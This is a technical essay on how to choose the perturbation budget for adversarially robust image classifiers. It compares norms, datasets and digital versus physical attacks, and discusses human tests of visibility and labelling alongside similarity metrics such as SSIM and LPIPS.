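# Choosing the perturbation budget for adversarially robust image classifiers in digital and physical settings

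## What a perturbation budget is

An image classifier is a program that sorts images into a fixed set of classes, such as the ten digits. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which learn to sort from labelled examples. Someone who knows such a network can make it misclassify an image by changing the image so slightly that people still read it correctly. Researchers call the altered image an adversarial example and the alteration a perturbation. If x is the original image, taken as a list of pixel values, and δ is the perturbation, the classifier receives x + δ.

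The perturbation budget, or margin, written ε, is the largest perturbation that the classifier has to withstand. A claim of robustness is meaningless without a stated budget, and a badly chosen budget can make the claim absurd. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) cites an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy on images of digits at a budget of 0.7, with pixel values running from 0 (black) to 1 (white). An attacker who can change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image into the same grey square. No classifier can tell which digit the image originally showed, so the 70% mostly reflects testing with one weak attack.

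### Threat models and norms

The perturbation budget is one part of the threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and can do. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), classifies attacks by the same criteria in its official taxonomy. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) argue in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that defenders should write down the threat model to make their claims falsifiable. Without one, either no experiment can contradict a defender's claim or almost any experiment can.

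The usual assumption about the attacker's knowledge is white-box access, meaning that the attacker has the model's full design and all its parameters. This is reasonable because a defender can't count on keeping a design secret, and rules sometimes require it to be public. *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (Kamal, Eada and colleagues, 2026) studies classifiers that decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a paper ballot, and notes that US voting-equipment standards forbid manufacturers from keeping their specifications proprietary.

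On capability, the threat model needs a way to measure δ. Four are in common use:

- ℓ∞ is the largest change to any single pixel value.
- ℓ2 is the Euclidean length of δ: square all the changes, add them up, take the root.
- ℓ1 is the sum of the absolute changes.
- ℓ0 is the number of pixels that change at all, by whatever amount. (Strictly speaking it isn't a norm, but everyone treats it as one.)

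Different norms can rank the same two perturbations in opposite orders. Brightening every pixel of a 784-pixel greyscale image by 0.01 gives a perturbation of size 0.01 in ℓ∞, 0.28 in ℓ2, 7.84 in ℓ1 and 784 in ℓ0. Changing a single pixel from black to white gives a perturbation of size 1 in all four. The single-pixel change is therefore 100 times as large as the brightening in ℓ∞, but only about an eighth as large in ℓ1.

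A budget is therefore meaningless without its norm, just as a robustness claim is meaningless without a budget. Carlini and colleagues point out that if a defender claims to withstand ℓ2 perturbations up to 1.5, an attacker who succeeds with some ℓ∞ perturbation below 0.1 has learned something useful about the system but hasn't disproved the claim. However, a classifier that withstands attacks in one norm may fail in another, which is why Kamal and colleagues ran six kinds of attack across the four measures.

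Carlini and colleagues concede that norm limits match real threats poorly, but defend them because they are precise and because a model that fails inside a small norm ball will almost certainly fail against less constrained attackers too. That seems right, but it only supports using some norm and some ε, and doesn't help choose the value. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, call the right set of perturbations a domain-specific question. Much of the field has settled that question by habit. Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, write that the set "typically" contains imperceptible changes.

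### From a budget to an accuracy figure

Clean accuracy is the share of images that a classifier gets right when nobody attacks it. For the attacked case, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, write the robust error as an expected worst case:

robust error(ε) = E₍x,y₎ [ max over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of 1{ f(x + δ) ≠ y } ]

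Here f is the classifier, y is the label of image x, and 1{…} equals 1 when the statement in braces is true and 0 when it is false. An image counts as an error if at least one perturbation within the budget produces a wrong answer. The formula averages these errors over images, and one minus that average is the ideal robust accuracy.

Nobody can try every perturbation, so testers search for a bad one, usually with projected gradient descent (PGD). The method starts from a random point within the budget. It computes how the network's loss (a score for how wrong its answer is) would respond to a small change in each pixel, and moves every pixel by a fixed small step α in the direction that raises the loss. Any pixel that has strayed more than ε from its original value goes back to the limit. Then it repeats. In symbols, with θ for the network's parameters and Π for the pulling back:

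xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign( ∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y) ) )

An older and weaker attack, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step of size ε and stops.

Adversarial training runs the same search inside the training loop. For each batch of training images, PGD finds perturbations that fool the current network, and the training step then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the perturbed images. The trainer has to fix ε before training begins. The resulting network is trained for that particular budget, and there is no general reason to expect it to be robust to perturbations outside it.

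The formula assumes that the label y stays the same whatever δ is, which is fair only if no perturbation within the budget changes the label people would give. Tramèr and colleagues show what happens when this condition fails, using a classifier of handwritten digits with a mathematical proof of at least 87% accuracy on the test set at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.4. One of them edited 50 digits by hand, within that budget, to look like different digits, and the team asked people to label the results. The classifier agreed with the people on 12% of them. The proof was sound, but it guaranteed that the classifier would keep giving the old label, which was no longer correct for many of these images.

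### Two datasets on one scale

Most of the customary numbers come from two small image datasets. MNIST contains greyscale handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 values per image. CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels, with 6,000 in each of ten classes. Each pixel has three colour values, so each image has 3,072. *SORA* (2026), a paper on faster adversarial training, gives the usual split as 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing.

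The customary ℓ∞ budgets are 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10, and Mądry and colleagues trained networks at both. The usual reasons given are that MNIST's nearly black-and-white pixels tolerate larger changes (*QShield*, 2026) and that a change of 8/255 leaves a photograph looking much the same (*Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, 2022). However, a human trial in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) suggests that people notice such changes to photographs more easily than the second reason implies.

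The two numbers are hard to compare because they use different pixel scales. Image files usually store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and papers often divide by 255 to get a range from 0 to 1. Mądry and colleagues use both conventions in one paper, writing 0.3 for MNIST and 8 for CIFAR-10. At a budget of 1/255, the attacker can lower a stored value by one, leave it alone or raise it by one, as *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception* (2026) explains. At 8/255, there are seventeen options per value, from −8 to +8. MNIST's 0.3 equals 76.5/255, nearly ten times the CIFAR-10 budget.

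That factor of ten depends on the norm, though. If every value in an image moves by the full ε, the squared changes add up to ε²d, where d is the number of values, so the ℓ2 length is ε√d, the largest the ℓ∞ budget allows. An attacker can reach this length on any image if ε is at most 0.5, because every pixel value can then move by ε in at least one direction. By the same reasoning, the largest ℓ1 length is εd.

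| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values per image (d) | 784 | 3,072 | 0.26 |
| ℓ∞ budget, 0–1 scale | 0.3 | 0.0314 | 9.6 |
| ℓ∞ budget, 0–255 scale | 76.5 | 8 | 9.6 |
| Largest ℓ2 length (ε√d) | 8.4 | 1.74 | 4.8 |
| Largest ℓ1 total (εd) | 235.2 | 96.4 | 2.4 |

These conversions give the largest perturbation that an ℓ∞ budget permits in another norm, but they are not a way to choose a budget in that norm. *How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) tests ordinary CIFAR-10 models at ℓ1 budgets of 2 and 4, and some robust ones at up to 12. Converting 8/255 to ℓ1 by the formula would give 96.4, eight times the largest of these. The tested budgets are so much smaller because an ℓ1 attacker can concentrate the whole perturbation in a few values. A total of 12 is enough to push twelve values all the way from 0 to 1, which an ℓ∞ attacker at 8/255 could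 not do to even one. *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) sets its ℓ2 budgets for MNIST on a separate scale from its ℓ∞ budgets. Its top level pairs an ℓ∞ budget of 32/255 with an ℓ2 budget of 2.0, although 32/255 permits an ℓ2 length of about 3.5.

That top level is called "Extreme High", but it is only 0.125, less than half of the customary 0.3. Words like "high" therefore give very little information about a budget's size. Budgets can also vary within a single paper. *Ignition Phase* (2025) tests its MNIST models with the fast gradient sign method at 16/255, 20-step PGD at 32/255 and 100-step PGD at 64/255. If accuracy fell along that sequence, the reader couldn't separate the effect of the stronger search from that of the larger budget.

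Mądry and colleagues tested an MNIST network, trained at a budget of 0.3, against three attacks at that same budget. Its accuracy is 98.8% on clean images, 95.6% against the fast gradient sign method, 93.2% against PGD with 40 steps, and 89.3% against PGD with 100 steps and 20 random restarts. The attacks differ only in how thoroughly they search for a perturbation within the budget. In practice, "robust accuracy" means accuracy under the strongest attack tried, which is why *RobustBench* (2020), a public benchmark for robust classifiers, treats any accuracy measured by attack as an upper bound on the true robust accuracy.

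On CIFAR-10, their network reaches 87.3% accuracy on clean images and 45.8% under 20-step PGD at 8/255. The same architecture with ordinary training reaches 95.2% on clean images. The budget that is nearly ten times smaller is by far the harder one to meet, and training for it also lowers clean accuracy. The size of ε therefore can't be used to compare difficulty across datasets.

Accuracy on MNIST also drops sharply once the perturbation budget goes just past 0.3, the value used in training. *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with $L_1$-based Adversarial Examples* (2017) describes this drop as expected.

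### Change at the source and change at the sensor

Everything so far assumes a digital attack, which *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) defines as directly manipulating input pixel values. In a physical attack, the attacker alters an object or a print, which a camera or scanner then captures. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) describes three stages: the attacker computes a perturbation digitally, turns it into something physical, and tests it through a scanner, camera or other sensor.

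A physical attack therefore has two sizes, one at the source and one at the sensor. The budget at the source limits δ, the change the attacker makes to the print or object. The classifier receives C(x + δ), where C is the combined effect of the ink, the light and the lens. The change at the sensor is C(x + δ) − C(x). We subtract C(x) rather than x because capture alters an untouched image too. A budget of 8/255 used to train a network on pixel arrays applies at the sensor and doesn't determine how much ink an attacker may use.

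How far the two sizes differ depends on the setup. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) reports that a large fraction of adversarial images still fooled a classifier when shown to it through a phone camera, even though the attack was not adjusted for the camera. Attacks fared worse in the ballot studies. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) found that printing and scanning on ordinary equipment drastically degraded the adversarial signal, although some attacks stayed strong enough to matter in a close race. Kamal and colleagues printed and scanned 144,000 adversarial examples and found that the ranking of attacks changed, from ℓ2 and ℓ∞ doing best on screen to ℓ1 or ℓ2 doing best on paper, depending on the model. A purely digital ε does not account for these effects. *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception* states that its reported budgets include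 no margin for surviving compression or rescaling, let alone printing.

This difference leads to a common rule of thumb that digital attacks call for a small budget that keeps the change invisible, while physical attacks call for a larger one that may allow visible changes as long as the image keeps its meaning. *Adversarial Wear and Tear* (2025) gives the usual reasoning that digital attackers accept a norm limit to stay imperceptible, while physical attacks are "more unconstrained and conspicuous" because their changes must survive lighting, pose and distance. *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing the Safety and Robustness of Autonomous Driving* (2025) draws much the same contrast in its definitions. The image must keep its meaning because a classifier hasn't been fooled if it fails to recognize a stop sign that people no longer read as one either.

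The rule is a fair description of what researchers usually do, but using it to set ε conflates how the change reaches the classifier with whether anyone would object on seeing it, and the first doesn't determine the second. In the ballot studies, the attack is physical because the attacker prints on paper, but it still fails if a voter looks at the bubble and notices something odd.

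## Deciding whether the change must be invisible or only keep the image's meaning

The ballot attacker has to hide the change because a voter who notices it can ask for another ballot. Someone who sprays graffiti on a stop sign doesn't have to hide it, because drivers who notice it still stop. The budget only has to cover changes below a certain size if a person would catch every larger one. If nobody would catch the larger changes, the budget has to cover any change that doesn't alter the correct label.

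The two criteria to choose from are invisibility and semantic consistency. Invisibility means that the viewer can't notice the perturbation. Semantic consistency allows a plainly visible perturbation as long as the human label (the class that people assign to the image) stays the same.

### What the viewer does

The choice depends on the answers to a few questions about the people who see the image:

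- Does anyone look at it, apart from people who want the attack to work?
- Do they look before the classifier's decision takes effect, or only afterwards?
- How long do they look, and do they have any reason to search for changes?
- Can they compare it with the original, or with something that ought to look identical?
- What would make them act: a wrong class, a hint of tampering, or only an image they can't read?

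When nobody inspects an upload on the website's behalf, the change only has to preserve the image's meaning, a criterion called semantic consistency. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) describe a pirate who streams a pay-per-view boxing match past an automatic copyright filter. The viewers are on the pirate's side and will tolerate cropping or footage refilmed from a television screen, so the change only has to leave the match watchable. The same criterion applies when someone posts compromising pictures to harass a person. Those viewers are neutral, and the attacker only needs the victim to be recognizable.

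Suppose a moderator opens each upload, rejects anything that looks doctored, and leaves the sorting to the classifier. The attacker then has to hide the change, so the criterion is invisibility. However, the moderator probably won't have the original, so a change that passes for an ordinary crop or camera filter may be good enough. If the moderator also checks the class, a perturbation that preserves the human label fails at any size, because the moderator will still read the image correctly. Similarly, Gilmer and colleagues point out that fooling a plate reader with a doctored licence plate achieves very little if a person reviews the traffic camera's photo. If users can only flag images after publication, a visible change may achieve the attacker's goal before anyone reacts.

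For a printed ballot, which must look blank, the criterion is invisibility. In the threat model of Mahmood and colleagues, the attacker compromises the printing stage, and the voter then inspects the ballot and fills it in. According to Kamal and colleagues, the voter must not think that the bubble is already filled, which is semantic consistency, or that someone has tampered with it, which is much stricter and comes close to invisibility. The voter has no clean copy of the ballot but can compare the bubble with others on the same page, which should all look identical. An attacker who controls the whole page could weaken this comparison by putting a decoy pattern on the rest.

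Drivers can see that a road sign has been altered and still ignore the change. A road crew might eventually replace the sign, but cars will have driven past it by then. In *Towards Robustness against Unsuspicious Adversarial Examples*, Tong, Guo and colleagues (2020) point out that the best-known physical attacks are clearly visible but easy to ignore. They call such changes unsuspicious, and note that invisibility is enough to avoid suspicion but far from necessary. The criterion for these changes is semantic consistency, which requires only that the image keep its meaning.

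The rule of thumb about digital and physical attacks gives the right answer for the moderator and the road sign, but the wrong one for the pirate stream and the ballot. It is a rough proxy for the viewer's role, so anyone who can answer the questions about the viewer directly doesn't need it.

### The argument that real attackers don't need small changes

Gilmer and colleagues doubt that any real attacker is limited to invisible changes. They classify attackers by the inputs each can submit. The most restricted attacker receives a random image and can only make changes that nobody could detect. A less restricted one can change the image in any way that preserves its content, such as the identity of the person in a photograph. Other attackers build the input from scratch. Some must make it look genuine, some must include a payload (a spam email has to deliver its advertisement), and some face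 no constraints. A perturbation budget doesn't describe attacks built from scratch, because there is no original image to measure a change from.

"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" (Gilmer et al., 2018) reports that well over fifty papers on defences assumed much the same rules: the attacker receives a random image and may change it by at most ε in some norm. The closest real attacker would be one who must stay undetectable. Gilmer et al. looked for a product or service where an attacker would face that restriction and found no compelling example. Subtlety often helps, for example by letting an attack run longer before anyone discovers it. But an attacker who fails with an invisible change can usually try a more visible one, or a different starting image.

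Attackers often have easier options than perturbing an image. Someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can put a bag over it or knock it down without knowing any machine learning. No perturbation budget covers this, and a self-driving car has to cope with missing signs anyway. An attacker can also submit unaltered images until the classifier gets one wrong, which Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack. Adversarial training often makes this attack easier because it lowers accuracy on unaltered images, as it did for Mądry and colleagues on CIFAR-10.

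Ian Goodfellow disagrees with his co-authors on the paper about how to weigh errors on unaltered images. He thinks that for security it matters more whether an attacker can easily find an error and reliably repeat it, and that the right trade-off depends on how often attackers are present. In one comparison that the paper reproduces, a particular robust model is worth choosing over an undefended one only if attackers of the assumed kind are present at least 7.1% of the time.

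Gilmer and colleagues also tested the MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues had trained at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3. They changed only background pixels (those more than two steps from any pixel brighter than 0.7), so the digits stayed readable, but the network's accuracy fell to 0%. A cruder attack, which drew a straight line across the image at a random angle, needed a median of six attempts to find an error. A larger ε would not have solved the problem, because the background changes were so big in every norm that a budget large enough to include them would also include images of other digits.

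I expect someone who favors small budgets to point to the ballot, which is closer to the missing example than anything in the 2018 paper.

The attacker can't choose a better starting image, because all blank bubbles look alike. A visible mark gives the voter a reason to return the ballot, although some voters would probably ignore a faint smudge. The example is still hypothetical, because Mahmood and colleagues attacked common types of model rather than a classifier from a real tabulator.

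### Small budgets as a worst-case test

A small budget can be a useful test even if no attacker stays within it. Carlini and colleagues list reasons to study robustness that don't involve an attacker. One is that random testing can miss rare failures. If a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing a failure, whereas a deliberate search for the worst case may find one quickly. Another is the gap between machines and people, since tiny perturbations can reduce a classifier that beats people on ordinary images to random guessing.

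A norm ball, the set of all images within ε of the original, makes this search well defined. If no change smaller than ε alters the class, every image in the ball also keeps the original's label, so testers don't have to ask people to label each one. Gilmer and colleagues accept this as a reason for using norm balls but object to papers that present the results as security. Goodfellow, who also co-wrote the Carlini paper, defends small-norm work as basic research. His talk *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) called the norm ball a nice way to formalize games for research but "not the real game".

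Researchers hoped that solving the toy problem of robustness within a norm ball would help with harder problems. Gilmer and colleagues reply that the best solutions train against the chosen norm, and that the resulting robustness doesn't seem to carry over to other threats. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a paper mainly about language models, describe the toy problem as still largely unsolved. They regard robustness within a norm ball as necessary but not sufficient for robustness in general, and *RobustBench* describes robustness to small perturbations in the same words.

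A classifier needs to be robust within a perturbation ball only if people would give every image in the ball the same label as the original. If the ball is large enough to include images that people would label differently, a classifier that never changes its answer gets those images wrong. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, therefore describes the norm and the radius as part of the modelling assumption.

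### Errors on both sides of any budget

Tramèr and colleagues make the limit precise. They write O(x) for the class that people would assign to image x, with O(x) = ⊥ if people could not assign any class. Start with an image x that the classifier f gets right, so that f(x) = O(x) = y, and consider another image x′ within ε of it. There are two ways to go wrong:

- x′ is a sensitivity example if f(x′) ≠ f(x) although people still see class y. The classifier reacted to a change that it should have ignored.
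- x′ is an invariance example if f(x′) = f(x) although O(x′) is now a different class. The classifier ignored a change that it should have reacted to.

The hand-edited digits that defeated the provably robust MNIST classifier are invariance examples.

The label-change distance is the size of the smallest perturbation that gives x a different class:

ε*(x) = min { ‖δ‖ : O(x + δ) ∉ {y, ⊥} }

ε*(x) depends on the image x and on the norm. Unreadable images don't count towards it, so a perturbation that turns a digit into a grey square doesn't determine ε*(x), even though people can no longer label the image. A budget based on semantic consistency may therefore have to be smaller than ε*(x) if the image becomes unreadable first.

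Ideally, a budget just below ε*(x) would cover every harmless change and no harmful one. This requires a distance that agrees with human judgement. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned if, for every image x, any image x₁ with the same human label is closer to x than any image x₂ with a different one:

dist(x, x₁) < dist(x, x₂)

The usual norms don't separate changes that alter an image's meaning from changes that preserve it. In one example, a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of 19 replaces a goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple, while random noise with the same norm leaves the goldfinch looking unchanged. A classifier that withstands every perturbation up to 19 has to call the pineapple a goldfinch. With any smaller budget, it could misclassify the noisy goldfinch and still meet its specification.

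More generally, if the norm is misaligned at x, no value of ε rules out both of the following errors. Let x₂ be the nearest image with a different class, at distance ε*(x), and let x₁ be an image farther away that still has the original label. If ε is below ε*(x), x₁ lies outside the ball, and the classifier may get it wrong. If ε is at least ε*(x), x₂ lies inside the ball, and a classifier that gives the same answer throughout the ball gets x₂ wrong.

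When ε*(x) is uncertain, there is good reason to err toward a smaller budget. A classifier trained with too small a budget might still classify x₁ correctly, since nothing in its training forces a mistake there, but one that meets too large a budget is guaranteed to misclassify x₂.

The location of a change can matter as much as its size. Tong and colleagues show a photograph of bears with ℓ∞ noise of up to 40/255. The picture still clearly shows bears when the noise covers only the background, but its content becomes ambiguous when the noise covers the animals. They propose a separate budget for each region, such as 4/255 on the main object and 20/255 on the background, and a term to discourage noise that attracts attention. This removes one source of misalignment, but it still relies on a norm within each region.

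### Why nobody can simply use a better distance

*RobustBench* lists several attempts to match human perception more closely, including limits on shifts in position and changes of colour. Tramèr and colleagues prove that a distance perfectly aligned with human perception is as hard to construct as a perfect classifier.

To prove this, suppose someone has an aligned distance for handwritten digits and ten labelled images, one of each digit. They can classify a new image by copying the label of the nearest stored image. If the new image is a 7, alignment guarantees that the stored 7 is closer than any other stored digit, so the label is correct. This nearest-neighbour classifier never makes a mistake on an image that people can label.

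Conversely, a perfect classifier gives an aligned distance. The distance between two images is 0 if the classifier puts them in the same class and 1 if it doesn't. But a budget of 0.5 under this distance simply allows any image with the same label, which restates semantic consistency without making it easier to test.

The lemma concerns perfect alignment over all images, which is far more than most defenders need. It does not rule out a distance that works tolerably well for the changes a particular attacker can make. Gilmer and colleagues observe that even this would involve some circularity, because some of the best available measures of image similarity use deep neural networks, and the measure would be used to test the robustness of such networks.

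### When invisibility gives the lower limit

No norm determines which criterion to use, so a defender has to choose one and find its limit in the norm being used. Invisibility normally gives the lower limit. An image's invisibility limit is the largest ε at which no perturbation within the budget is noticeable. Viewers give the same label to two images they can't tell apart, so every perturbation within this limit preserves the label, and ε*(x) must be larger. Gilmer and colleagues take it as an axiom that an altered image nobody can distinguish from the original has the same content.

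This order applies to the limits, not to every individual change. Shifting an image by one pixel is hard to notice, but for most images it is a large perturbation in any of the usual norms. An attacker whose changes must be invisible can therefore still exceed a small ε.

The argument also assumes that the same people judge visibility and class under the same conditions, and that they can compare the image with the original. Tramèr and colleagues turn a handwritten 3 into a 5 by changing only 20 pixels, and someone who sees only the result may see an ordinary 5. So if "invisible" just means that nothing looks odd, the limit for invisibility can be higher than ε*(x), and the defender should use ε*(x) instead.

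Haste has a similar effect. Carlini et al. and Gilmer et al. both cite evidence that some adversarial perturbations can fool people who see an image only briefly. Such a viewer could mislabel the image without noticing that anyone had altered it.

The order can also fail when the label doesn't come from the viewer. In the ballot datasets of Mahmood and colleagues, an optical scanner supplied the labels, and many of the images are artificial marks close to its threshold between blank and filled. Darkening such a mark too slightly for a voter to see might change its official label. Using human judges doesn't fully solve this, because municipalities have different rules for reading stray marks and half-filled bubbles.

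Finally, the order holds within each image, but a defender usually sets one ε for a whole dataset. A change that is invisible in a busy photograph may have the same ℓ2 size as one that covers a small object in another photograph and changes its class. An average invisibility limit can therefore exceed the label-change distance of some images, so a single budget has to account for the images with the smallest ε*(x).

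## Measuring what people see and what label they give

A defender can find an image's invisibility limit and its label-change distance ε*(x) only by testing people, and each needs a separate test. In the first test, people say whether they notice a change, and in the second, they say what the image shows.

### The visibility test

The standard test shows the original and an altered copy side by side, in random order, and makes the viewer say which is which. A viewer who sees no difference has to guess and will be right half the time. The tester repeats this at many sizes of change and looks for the size at which viewers beat chance by an agreed amount. *Learning to Observe* (2019) used this method to find how far the exposure of one object in a photograph could shift before people noticed, fitting a Weibull curve to each viewer's answers on each image. In its usual form, the curve is

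P(correct) = ½ + ½ · (1 − exp(−(ε/a)ᵇ))

where a and b set the position and steepness of the rise from 50% to 100%. The visibility threshold is the ε at which the curve reaches the agreed level, such as 75% correct.

If viewers guess whenever they see nothing, a threshold of 75% correct means they saw the change in half of the trials. Someone who claims that a change is invisible should use a lower threshold, such as 55%, which means viewers saw it in one trial out of ten. But a defender who relies on voters to catch every larger change needs a threshold well above 75%, because a change just past the 75% threshold still goes unnoticed about half the time.

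Measuring low levels also takes many trials. Near chance, the standard error of the share of correct answers is 0.5/√n for n trials, so 400 trials are needed for a score of 55% to be two standard errors above chance. *Assessing invariance to affine transformations in image quality metrics* (2024) collected 1,500 choices from five observers, who each judged 20 levels of distortion 15 times. That gives 75 choices per level and a standard error of almost six percentage points, although the fitted curve is more precise because it pools all the levels.

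*Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* showed 330 people one image at a time and asked whether it was perturbed. This is closer to the position of a moderator who doesn't have the original. Each person judged ten photographs in five versions, one clean and the others perturbed at 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. Since 40 of the 50 images were perturbed, someone who always answered "perturbed" would be right 80% of the time. The detection rate is therefore informative only alongside the rate at which people call clean images perturbed.

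In *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust* (2022), fifty people saw two images in succession, for 100 milliseconds each, and reported whether they were completely identical. In *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification* (2019), viewers rated the altered image on a five-point scale from "very annoying" to "imperceptible". These viewers knew which of the two images was altered, so the design does not check whether people who reported a difference could see it.

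Viewing distance and magnification determine how big each pixel looks. The viewers in that rating study sat about seven picture heights from the screen, so the picture's height spanned about 8 degrees of their view. At that distance, each pixel of an image 224 pixels high covers about 2 arcminutes, close to the limit of normal eyesight. A CIFAR-10 image enlarged to the same height has pixels of about 15 arcminutes, which viewers can easily see as separate squares. A visibility threshold measured on enlarged thumbnails therefore doesn't apply to images at their normal size.

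### The label test

In a label test, people see altered images one at a time, without the originals, and say which class each one shows. Several people label each image, and the tester sets the required majority in advance. An image's label counts as changed only if that majority agrees on a new class. The result is the share of images whose label changes at each ε.

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues ran an early label test with 349 people for *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015). They measured distortion as the share of pixels changed in an MNIST digit. People classified 90% of the digits correctly when the distortion was below 14.29%, or 112 of the 784 pixels, and 71% above that. These figures don't separate digits that had turned into other digits from digits that had become unreadable. Only the first group matters for ε*(x), so a label test should offer "none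 of these" as an answer.

The answer options in a label test also affect its results. Zhou and Firestone (2019) reported in *Humans can decipher adversarial images* that people can anticipate the labels machines give to adversarial images, from patterns like television static to photographs. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) disputed this in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*. They found that the agreement was weak and fell to near chance when they controlled for the choice of images, the answer options and the attack algorithm. With few options, people could make an educated guess from a superficial feature, such as a colour. A test that offers only the original class and the attacker's target class has the same weakness.

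Both tests can also give too large a limit if the tester tries the wrong perturbations. If a perturbation of ℓ2 size 10 changes the label people give an image, ε*(x) is at most 10. If it doesn't, a different perturbation of the same size still might. Likewise, if one perturbation is invisible, others of the same size may not be.

*Foveation-based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples* (2015) gives rough visibility thresholds, based on its authors' own impressions rather than a panel of viewers. Perturbations became visible at an ℓ∞ size of about 100 on the 0–255 scale for the BFGS attack and about 15 for a sign-based attack. The average change per pixel was about 15 in both cases, but the sign-based attack spreads its change evenly, while BFGS has high peaks. An ℓ∞ budget of 100 chosen by looking at BFGS images would therefore also permit sign-based perturbations far above their visibility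 threshold.

### Flat regions and textured regions

The same noise is easier to see on a clear sky than on grass, because the texture of the grass hides it. *VIP* (Brachemi Meftah, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2025) found this with perturbations that stop a vision-language model, which answers questions about images, from detecting a chosen object. The paper concluded that the suitable budget depends on the image region.

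The study also compared attacks with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2 against attacks with no budget. On both models tested, the attacks without a budget produced images that scored closer to the originals on SSIM and LPIPS. An attack that may change every pixel by up to 0.2 can put strong noise on flat areas, where it is most conspicuous. SSIM and LPIPS are computed similarity scores, however, so the comparison doesn't test what people can see.

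### What SSIM and LPIPS compute

SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares brightness, contrast and structure. In the form given by the German AI institute appliedAI, the score for images x and x′ is

SSIM(x, x′) = (2μμ′ + C₁)(2s + C₂) / ((μ² + μ′² + C₁)(σ² + σ′² + C₂))

where μ and μ′ are the mean pixel values, σ and σ′ are the standard deviations, s is the covariance between the images, and C₁ and C₂ are small constants that prevent division by zero. Software usually computes this in small windows and averages the results. Identical images score 1.

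SSIM partly accounts for texture. Suppose every value in a window moves up or down by 8/255 at random, without changing the mean. With the usual C₂ of 0.0009 on the 0–1 scale, a perfectly flat window scores about 0.48. A textured window with a standard deviation of 0.2 scores about 0.99, because the noise adds little to the variation already there.

LPIPS, or learned perceptual image patch similarity, uses a neural network trained to classify images. It feeds both images through the network, takes the internal features Fₗ at several layers l, normalizes them, and adds up the weighted squared differences:

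LPIPS(x, x′) = Σₗ (1/HₗWₗ) Σₚ ‖wₗ ⊙ (Fₗ(x)ₚ − Fₗ(x′)ₚ)‖²

Here p runs over the Hₗ × Wₗ positions in layer l, ⊙ multiplies matching entries, and identical images score 0. LPIPS fits the weights wₗ to the choices of people who saw an original with two distorted versions and picked the closer one. This trains the score to rank distortions but doesn't provide a value below which people see no difference.

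Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, used both scores to compare an 8/255 attack with JPEG compression and cropping. Their attack leaves a model's answer unchanged but distorts its confidence in that answer. The attacked images have a mean SSIM of 0.892 and a mean LPIPS of 0.067. They also saved the clean images as JPEG files at quality 95, and separately cropped them by two pixels and resized them. On both scores, the attack changes the image more than the JPEG compression and less than the crop. They report that the perturbation is perceptible on close inspection in a minority of images, and they make "no claim of invisibility". LPIPS also varies widely between images, reaching 0.385 on the worst one.

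Other papers are less cautious despite similar or worse scores. *Unlearnable Faces* (2026), which alters photographs to keep face-recognition systems from learning from them, calls its perturbations imperceptible at native resolution, with an LPIPS of 0.161 at the same budget. In *Protective Perturbations Must Survive the Resize* (2026), nine ways of protecting photographs against AI editing have almost the same SSIM at 4/255, but their LPIPS differs by a factor of three. Part of this difference may arise because the paper computes SSIM at full resolution and LPIPS after shrinking the photographs.

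| Change to the image | SSIM | LPIPS | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG at quality 95 | 0.967 | 0.006 | Khanmohammadi and colleagues |
| Nine protection methods, 4/255 | 0.953–0.966 | 0.067–0.207 | *Protective Perturbations Must Survive the Resize* |
| Confidence attack, 8/255 | 0.892 | 0.067 | Khanmohammadi and colleagues |
| Face protection, 8/255 | 0.917 | 0.161 | *Unlearnable Faces* |
| Object-hiding attack, 20/255 | 0.937–0.938 | 0.039 | Brachemi Meftah and colleagues |
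| Two-pixel crop and resize | 0.696 | 0.074 | Khanmohammadi and colleagues |

The rows are only roughly comparable, because the images, their resolution and possibly the LPIPS networks differ. Even so, they give reason not to convert ε into a similarity score or the reverse. The attack at 20/255 has a lower LPIPS than either attack at 8/255, perhaps because it stops as soon as the model misses the object and so may not use its whole budget. Few people would notice the crop, but it has by far the worst SSIM because SSIM compares the images position by position and the crop moves every edge slightly.

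Colour causes a similar problem. *Anti-I2V* (2026) argues that SSIM over-penalises colour shifts that people barely notice. The argument is plausible, but it also excuses the low SSIM of the paper's own method.

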